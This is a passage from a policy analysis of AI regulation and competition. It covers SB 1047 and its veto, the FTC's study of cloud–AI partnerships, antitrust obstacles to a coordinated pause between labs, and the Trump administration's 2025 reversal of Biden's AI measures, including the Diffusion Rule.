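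Anthropic had offered to support the bill if it was amended. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between its own proposed version and the original. It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs but was "not certain of this". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training frontier models, wrote on X on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill.

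The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047, objecting to making developers answer for what other people did with their models. Trade associations representing insurers, land-title companies and fuel retailers also opposed the bill, although these businesses were unlikely to train a covered model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and feared that it would duplicate federal efforts. The concern about duplication became much weaker less than four months after the veto, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

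The bill also had supporters who were not safety campaigners. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which wanted public control over large technology companies. The Service Employees International Union's California council and several small AI firms backed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, would support it only with amendments.

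Academics also disagreed about the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it had no licensing regime. The signatories were two AI pioneers, a law professor and the co-author of a standard AI textbook. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source development.

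Several California Democrats in Congress, including former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, opposed their own party's bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, acknowledging that the latest amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

Google and OpenAI opposed the bill alongside the investors who accused them of wanting a cartel, which does not fit Andreessen's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. One explanation is that the bill offered incumbents little protection. It exempted almost every potential rival, required no licence that could keep newcomers out, and exposed the leading companies to lawsuits. Large companies might still favour a different kind of regulation, so their opposition to SB 1047 does not rule out their seeking regulatory capture elsewhere.

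### Whether it threatened start-ups

Few start-ups would have had any duties under the final text. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold. A company could have built applications, trained its own models for tens of millions of dollars, or fine-tuned someone else's for $9 million without writing a safety plan. A well-funded newcomer such as xAI could have crossed both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost threshold, but a company able to spend that much on one training run can afford an auditor, and it would not have had to wait for an official's approval.

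Legal risk is harder to dismiss. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" are familiar terms in negligence law, but no court had applied them to a frontier model. An injunction that stopped sales for three months would hurt Google much less than a company with only one model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill's lighter treatment of models built on existing ones would discourage companies from training new ones and so entrench the incumbents. The bill did create that incentive, but the higher cost of training a new model already discouraged companies far more than any difference in legal duties would.

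Start-ups had better reason to worry about losing access to open models. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, warned in a letter that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). The bill would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July, because the model was well below the computing threshold. A larger successor might have crossed both thresholds, and start-ups with no legal duties under the bill would then have depended on Meta's willingness to release it.

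The narrower shutdown duty removed one obstacle to publication, because Meta would not have had to shut down other people's copies. But the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm also applied to its derivatives. Because users can remove a model's refusals, Meta would have needed evidence that the model was not dangerous without them, or that it added little to what people could already find. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, said that developers could still open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably judging the risk.

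Given NTIA's findings on weapons, Meta could probably have met the bill's standard for a model with 2024-level abilities. As models improved, the bill could have blocked the release of the strongest open models, as it was meant to do if they could help cause mass casualties. The effect on start-ups would then have depended on how cautious Meta's lawyers were in doubtful cases. California would also have had little power over a Chinese laboratory that published its model's weights, so start-ups might have turned to Chinese models.

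### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, or more so. He did not mention start-ups or open-source models, although opponents had spent months arguing that the bill would crush small firms.

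Newsom was right that the bill could not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. The state agency could lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum training cost. SB 1047 also had no equivalent to the lower threshold that Biden's executive order set for models trained on biological data. The reportedly low cost of DeepSeek's R1, released four months after the veto, made Newsom's concern more plausible. But covering cheap models would mean regulating many more companies, including the small ones that the $100 million minimum protected.

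Newsom's other main complaint was that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. His argument is close to IBM's case for regulating uses, but it overstates what the bill required. The developer would test the model as a whole for critical harms and would have no extra duties when a customer used it to recommend a restaurant. Rules on use would also do little to deter criminals, which is the weakness in Howard's similar argument.

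Governor Newsom agreed with much of what Senator Wiener, the bill's author, had argued. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted any such law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and he pointed to guidance being prepared by the federal AI Safety Institute.

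Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had criticised the bill for both not going far enough and going too far. Those criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover too few models and too many uses of each one. But Newsom did not explain how to fix both problems without placing duties on far more companies. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said that without the bill, AI companies faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. His co-sponsors were harsher. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed it on the power of a wealthy industry.

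Wiener also complained that Newsom's office had not offered these criticisms while the legislature could still amend the bill. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

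## Antitrust inquiries and public computing as the alternative

SB 1047 would have placed duties on the largest developers. Some critics of those companies thought the more basic problem was that there were so few large developers, and that even these depended on larger companies for money and chips. The critics looked to antitrust law, which can stop a dominant firm from shutting out rivals, and to public computing, in which a government provides computing power to people who cannot afford to rent enough of it.

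### The three deals that the FTC studied

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In each partnership, a cloud provider, which rents out computing in its data centres, had invested in a frontier developer. The staff study that followed a year later, FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), gathered the publicly reported sums:

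| Partnership | Invested by the cloud provider | Cloud spending promised by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | Billions, exact sum not public |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud providers invested in AI developers came back to them as spending on cloud services. In September 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, an amount equal to the first half of Amazon's investment. Amazon still had to pay to supply the computing, but the arrangement limited its risk. One provider noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

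The contracts also restricted the developers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud comparable to those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first or reserve a much better one for its own customers.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build their own models, and the partnerships gave them inside information about competitors. To varying degrees, they received their partners' models, training methods, chip plans, finances and customer figures. One provider called this a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need, according to a blog post by FTC staff. The providers can also see how well other developers' models sell on their clouds.

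Changing cloud providers is slow even when a contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. Software written for one maker's chips may not run on another's, and Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their clouds.

Smaller companies had trouble getting chips. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not sign long contracts. An internal document also contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. These documents are the study's most direct evidence that the big deals left fewer chips for everyone else, although a general shortage would have hurt small customers even without those deals.

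### What the FTC did not conclude

The staff listed only "areas to watch": access to computing and talent, switching costs, and the flow of sensitive information. They did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. Nor did they define a market or measure any effect on competition, which would have required evidence from companies outside the study.

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish, according to the FTC's announcement, but the two Republicans objected to that list. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to ensure that the large technology companies did not blunt a competitive threat by controlling AI developers.

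President Trump made Ferguson chairman a few days later. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the study's significance under the new administration as uncertain. British regulators had opened and closed inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships. The FTC did begin investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but over possible harm to consumers, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

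An antitrust case against the partnerships would have faced a difficulty, because their money helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier. One company in the study believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that such partnerships were an important way to get the computing power. Forbidding them might have left fewer frontier developers. Narrower remedies, such as ending exclusivity or keeping a partner's secrets from the provider's own model builders, would avoid that risk.

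Large companies can also absorb a rival without formally buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its technology. Google made the same kind of deal with Character.AI that year, as did Amazon with Adept. FTC staff noted that one venture capital firm described such deals as "Big Tech consolidating AI talent".

### Public computing and its scale

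The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, as Biden's executive order had directed. Researchers and teachers apply for time on government supercomputers and commercial clouds, and for access to data and models. A federal task force had recommended a full version costing $2.6 billion over six years, but by the end of 2025 Congress had not provided that money. The programme was meant to reduce researchers' dependence on large companies, but the pilot relied on gifts from them, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft, as well as on agencies' existing budgets.

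The full version would have cost about $430 million a year. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon alone came to $800 million a year. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At that price, the annual NAIRR budget could have paid for about six runs if it had paid for nothing else. The gifts from Nvidia and Microsoft together would not have covered one run. The task force's plan could therefore, in principle, have paid to train a frontier model of that time, but only by turning away most of the researchers it was meant to serve.

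SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California. After the governor vetoed that bill, the legislature included CalCompute in SB 53, which directs a consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027. The cluster would preferably be based at the University of California. The provision takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

Public computing on this scale can train people and let academics test open models and study how they work, but it cannot create a competitor to OpenAI. FTC staff observed that the skills needed to build large models are rare and hard to acquire outside the leading developers and cloud companies. Training more people in those skills would help start-ups, although the best-funded companies could still hire them away.

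### How competitive the market is

Advocates of competition disagreed about whether the AI market had a competition problem. FTC Chair Lina Khan warned that partnerships with large technology companies could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". In April 2025 Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, told a House antitrust subcommittee that the market was already "vibrant and competitive" and that overregulation was the threat to it. He criticised the FTC for dwelling on harms that might emerge while ignoring how ChatGPT had surprised the largest technology companies.

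Chilson cited the economist George Stigler's 1971 work on regulatory capture. He asked Congress to limit developers' liability when other people misuse their models, and to protect companies that follow clear minimum standards. He also wanted the government to release more of its data for AI training. This resembles public computing, since the government would provide an input that small firms struggle to obtain.

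His best evidence was that 11 developers had built models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024. The Epoch AI count he cited covered models trained at GPT-4's scale, so it measured investment more directly than ability. GPT-4 also dated from 2023, and matching it a year later doesn't show that other developers can overtake the leaders, only that they can follow them. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. Newcomers can still join them. xAI did so with Grok 3 less than two years after its founding, but it needed billions of dollars.

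Chilson's figures on market share mostly concern parts of the AI industry other than models. Amazon's share of cloud computing had fallen from 33% to 30%, but much of what it lost went to Microsoft and Google, the other two investors the FTC studied. Accenture, the largest firm in AI consulting and related services, had only 7% of that business. The venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic took 40% of businesses' spending on models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Two years earlier, by its estimate, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. By these estimates, the three companies together had 88% of the spending in 2025, and Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the leader.

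The gap in ability supports the same conclusion. In CAISI's tests, strong Chinese open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind American ones. Customers who can use a model several months behind the best therefore have many suppliers and falling prices, while those who need the best model have only a handful to choose from.

Chilson was right about applications and about the companies that follow the frontier, where entry is easy and competition is intense. At the frontier, the leaders compete hard with each other, but few others can join them. Overregulation cannot have caused this concentration, which came before the rules, and the FTC study did not show that the partnerships caused it. The cost of chips explains more of it than either theory, and neither deregulation nor a ban on exclusive contracts would lower that cost much.

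### When rivals agree to slow down

Antitrust law also limits what safety advocates can ask of the leading companies. The obvious way for laboratories to end their race is to agree to slow down together, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, and that a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

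Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
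- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.
- If the companies sign a pact with each other, a court might condemn it per se.

A pause works best when companies make firm commitments, check on each other and penalise anyone who cheats. Those same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

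A safety defence may fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

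Much safety work is far less restrictive than a pause. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests. Sharing a method for detecting bioweapons requests, for example, doesn't limit anyone's output. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. An earlier article in Lawfare had proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, suggested asking whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. Joint research would usually pass that test, whereas a pause is designed to restrict output.

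### The request for an exemption and the replies

The dispute became public in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that frontier companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

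Ferguson answered on 15 September at Georgetown University. He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He said that companies that want both new regulations and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the combination (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

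The remarks that Godoy quotes do not contain the word "cartel", although people often summarise this reply as a warning about one. Andreessen had made that charge in 2023 against companies seeking regulation. Ferguson's more specific point was that an exemption would let the leading companies agree not to outrun each other, while regulation would make it harder for anyone else to catch up. Together, the two could protect the leaders from competition with each other and with newcomers, even if each had a sound safety purpose.

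Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, in federal court in California. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported their claim that the companies had coordinated a slowdown, which could harm paying subscribers. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It contains no leaked emails and relies on executives' statements and press reports as evidence of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk. This evidence does not clearly show an agreement, since rivals can each call for a slowdown, and even meet to discuss safety, without agreeing to slow down.

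The administration hardened its position in October, when officials dismissed the companies' approach as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. The difference matters because permission to discuss test results is much harder to abuse than permission to agree on release dates. Critics of corporate power also objected. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed their own structure for safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or existing law was enough.

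Felstead preferred a statute ordering developers to stop at set levels of danger, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved in that direction in November, outlining legislation that included speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. Legislation would take the decision about pace away from the companies, which answers much of the cartel objection but does not settle Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry. A speed limit on the leaders alone would let their rivals catch up, but the rivals' models would then pose the same dangers. If Congress extended the limit to those rivals, it would help preserve the leaders' advantage.

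## The federal reversal of 2025

The suspicion that safety rules would protect the leading companies had already helped overturn federal policy once. In the 2024 election campaign, investors and Republican politicians made this suspicion part of their case against President Biden's approach to AI. The Trump administration withdrew Biden's main measures in 2025.

### Little Tech and the Republican platform

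The investors Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out their programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024. They used "Little Tech" to mean technology start-ups, as opposed to Big Tech incumbents, and called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They promised to back or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

Andreessen and Horowitz argued that a start-up begins with a weaker brand, fewer customers and less money than its established rivals, which can add to that lead by persuading the government to adopt rules that newcomers cannot meet. Over time, they said, this produces monopolies, slow productivity growth and national decline. As signs of regulatory capture, they pointed to high prices in health care, education and housing. Those industries are heavily regulated, but their prices also reflect the cost of labour and land, so high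 prices are weak evidence of capture.

The agenda devotes little space to AI. It complains that regulators had used investigations and threats against blockchain companies and were getting permission to do the same to AI companies. It also objects to regulators who stop large companies from buying start-ups, a point on which the investors disagree with antitrust critics. A venture fund often makes its money when a large company buys one of its start-ups, but that start-up then no longer competes with the buyer. The agenda therefore does more to help companies enter a market than to keep the market competitive afterwards.

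In its platform that July, the Republican Party promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". Trump had been signalling this since soon after Biden signed the order, according to Fortune (2024). In the same passage, the party accused the order of imposing left-wing ideas but did not mention start-ups. J.D. Vance, a former venture capitalist and Trump's running mate, did make the competition argument, saying in a remark collected by Improve the News that AI regulations would make it harder for new entrants to innovate.

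Andreessen endorsed Trump that summer and gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting him, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* found the Little Tech label hollow because Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest incumbents.

### What Andreessen said officials told him

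After the election, Andreessen gave interviewers a more serious reason for his choice. He said Biden officials had told him in meetings in the spring of 2024 that they would allow only two or three AI companies.

His wording varied. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had described "full government control" of a few large companies and had said start-ups should not even begin because the government would not let them succeed (transcribed by Inside Analysis). In another version, which the conservative Media Research Center (2026) later revived, officials would wrap the big companies "in a government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did. TechCrunch (2024) quoted him as saying that officials told his firm not to fund AI start-ups, and noted that nobody knew whom he had met or how the others remembered the discussion.

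Andreessen gave the most detailed version in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (Douthat, 2025). He said that in May 2024 he and Horowitz met senior White House staff, who described an agenda for a second Biden term. According to his account as printed by Mind Matters, the staff said that AI would belong to two or three large companies under direct government control and that "There will be no start-ups." Andreessen said the plan shocked them both, and they asked how anyone could control or ban open-source AI when it was only mathematics and code on the internet.

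Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three, denied the story in December 2024. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He added that he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies and had never heard anyone propose such an arrangement. Altman had an interest in denying that OpenAI had sought protection, but he had no obvious reason to shield the outgoing officials, and he called the administration ineffective in the same interview.

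Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a less direct reply. In March 2025, Klein played him Andreessen's account in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* and asked whether it matched their conversation. Buchanan said that he had met Andreessen once and that they had discussed start-ups and competitiveness. He did not say whether anyone had made the remarks. He pointed to the administration's record, including the competition section of the 2023 executive order and a memo telling federal agencies to buy AI from a wide range of vendors. He also denied that the leading laboratories had asked for the order's reporting requirement, saying that they had not known it was coming and that some were unhappy about it.

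The published record mostly supports Buchanan. In January 2024 the White House held a listening session on AI and competition with antitrust officials and groups such as the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. White House (2024) records a commitment to apply antitrust law to new industries as they develop. Two months after the alleged May meeting, NTIA advised against restricting open weights. Biden's executive order required the largest developers to report their safety tests but did not empower anyone to deny a start-up permission to train a model.

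Public measures from Biden's first term cannot rule out a private plan for a second, though. Buchanan's interview suggests how both men could be telling the truth as they understood it. He said that the rising cost of training pushed the industry towards big companies, and that the administration had resisted this. If an official predicted that only two or three companies would survive at the frontier and that the government would have to regulate them, an investor might have taken this as an announcement of policy. But Andreessen quoted officials as saying that they would not permit start-ups, which is more than a prediction. Although his account is good evidence of why he turned against Biden, without notes or another witness it is poor evidence of what Biden would have done.

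### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden measure closest to Andreessen's description came after the election. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced worldwide controls on advanced AI chips and some model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, took effect that day but gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule allowed the government to refuse a sale, whereas the 2023 executive order had only required developers to submit information.

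The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Destination | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States' 18 closest allies and partners | No cap |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Effectively none |

The middle group included friendly countries such as India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that officials would normally approve licences for each of these countries until it had used up its allocation, and then normally refuse them. This would have favoured early buyers. Silicon Republic's *US announces new export rule to curb misuse of AI chips* reported that orders of up to roughly 1,700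 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Universities and small businesses could therefore still buy chips in small quantities.

Large cloud companies could avoid most of these limits by becoming "universal validated end users". A company headquartered in the United States or a close ally could apply once, meet security standards, and then build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States.

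The limits on American cloud companies with this status were percentages of their chips, so the largest companies had the most freedom to expand abroad. A company with a million advanced chips would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put at most 250,000 outside the allied group. It could put up to 7%, or 70,000, in a single capped country, more than the standard allocation for all that country's ordinary buyers combined. A company with 20,000 chips could get the same status but could put only 1,400 in such a country. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that American technology companies could continue making large investments in most of the world without case-by-case licensing.

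A foreign company in the middle group could apply for a national version of the status, which let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, far more than an ordinary buyer could. To qualify, it had to meet American security requirements.

The rule also restricted the export of weights for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the release of a stronger open model could free more closed models from the controls. Exempting these closed models makes sense as security policy, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. The exemption for open weights is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account of an administration that meant to ban open-source AI.

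Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* that the rule was meant to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries. That is a fair reading, but the rule concentrated training geographically without limiting the number of American developers. A start-up in Texas could buy or rent as many chips as it could afford. The rule held back foreign newcomers and smaller cloud providers that wanted to expand abroad, while the likely winners included Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which were already financing OpenAI and Anthropic.

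### Who objected to the rule, and how it ended

Nvidia, which sells most of the affected chips, called the rule misguided and warned that buyers would turn to other suppliers. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider with large plans to expand abroad, argued that the rule would give Chinese competitors much of the world market. The European Commission complained that the rule split EU members into different groups.

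The rule gave Microsoft preferred status, and the company said at first that it could comply. In February 2025, however, it asked the new administration to remove the caps on the middle group of countries, arguing that they would otherwise buy from China. Its objection weakens the idea that the rule was simply a favour to the largest cloud companies. Anthropic, which wanted to keep chips away from China, supported the rule and asked for tighter limits on small orders, which smugglers could exploit.

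The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised the rule for burdening American companies and insulting dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. The bureau told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. The same day, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

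The withdrawal did little for American start-ups, because the rule had not stopped them from buying chips at home. It helped chip makers, cloud companies and wealthy foreign governments. Nine days later, OpenAI announced a very large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries whose chip imports the rule had capped. The withdrawal thus removed an obstacle for a leading frontier developer as well as for its possible rivals.

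### The January orders

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published by the White House as *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*. The order set a U.S. policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI systems free from ideological bias.

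Fortune (2025) pointed out that the new order named no specific rule that was holding AI back. The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan.

The repeal made little immediate difference to developers. The largest ones no longer had to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but Buchanan told Klein that some chief executives had estimated that sharing their test results took one day of an employee's work. The repeal's larger effects were to end the government's right to know who was training the largest models and to signal that heavier duties would not follow.

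Some Biden policies survived for a while. In his last week in office, Biden signed an order to speed up the construction of data centres and their power supply. Trump kept it until July, then replaced it with his own order on faster permits. Both administrations wanted frontier developers to build in the United States and were willing to help them do so.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, with open weights, on the day Trump took office. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

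DeepSeek had built R1 from an earlier model, V3. Its technical report on V3 gave the number of parameters in use for each token as 37 billion and the training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation for training compute gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training V3 took about 3% of the 10^26 operations set as the threshold in Biden's order. The further training that turned V3 into R1 would not have brought the total close to that threshold. The widely quoted cost of nearly $6 million is about 2.8 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed price of $2 per hour. It covered only V3's official training run, and DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments.

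Supporters of the competitive approach took R1 as proof that a newcomer could approach the frontier without an enormous budget. They also argued that heavy rules on American open models would lead developers worldwide to build on Chinese ones. Altman said within days that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source, and OpenAI released two open-weight models that August. R1 is weaker evidence that any small start-up could do the same, because DeepSeek had the backing of a Chinese hedge fund, skilled researchers and thousands of chips.

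Supporters of tighter controls thought R1 exposed a weakness in the old controls but did not show that controls were useless. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits, which Washington had since tightened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that R1's low cost was roughly in line with the industry's normal rate of improvement. He argued that if each chip could produce more capable models, denying chips to China became more important.

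R1 did the most damage to the case for domestic licensing. Licensing a few developers protects the public only if those developers are the ones whose models have dangerous abilities. After R1, officials had to assume that a foreign laboratory, which no American licence would bind, could publish a model nearly as capable as the American leaders' within months. Licensing could still have protected the public from the first model to reach a new level of danger, but that protection now looked shorter-lived and the burden on American companies looked heavier.

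### Vance in Paris

Vice President Vance took this argument to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Earlier summits in the series had focused on safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse a promising technology. He said that when a very large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He promised a level playing field for big and small developers, and warned European governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies.

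Vance's question is sensible, but it only helps when incumbents want the rule. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all objected to SB 1047, so by his test their opposition would have counted in the bill's favour. Answering the question also doesn't show whether the danger is real.

Buchanan accepted much of the speech but disagreed that safety and opportunity were in conflict. He told Klein that early American railways had so many crashes that people were reluctant to travel on them. Signals that kept trains apart, air brakes and standard track widths then made rail travel safer and helped the industry grow. Klein offered nuclear power as the opposite case. Its accidents mostly killed few people but frightened the public, and its advocates believe the rules that followed strangled the industry.

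The railway comparison holds only if a proven safeguard exists. Congress required air brakes on trains in 1893, long after engineers had shown that they worked. Nobody had an equally reliable safeguard for frontier models in 2025, so requiring one might have stopped development without making anyone safer. Asking developers to report their test results required no such safeguard and would have helped officials learn when one was needed.

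### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan presents AI as a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure and international policy.

The plan directed agencies to find and remove rules that hindered AI, with suggestions from the public. It also ordered a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to check whether they relied on legal theories that would burden AI companies. Biden's antitrust officials had treated enforcement against dominant firms as a way to help newcomers compete, whereas the plan treated it as a possible obstacle. The plan also proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws, an early step in the dispute over state regulation.

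The plan encouraged open models, going further than NTIA, which a year earlier had accepted open weights while watching for danger. Its reasons were that open American models could become global standards and that businesses and researchers could run them without sending sensitive data to another company. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release.

The plan also addressed start-ups' difficulty renting chips without a long contract, which the FTC's study had described. It proposed a financial market for computing, like those for commodities, so that buyers could get smaller amounts for shorter periods. It supported the National AI Research Resource, the public computing pilot begun under Biden. None of these measures came with enough money to create a new frontier developer.

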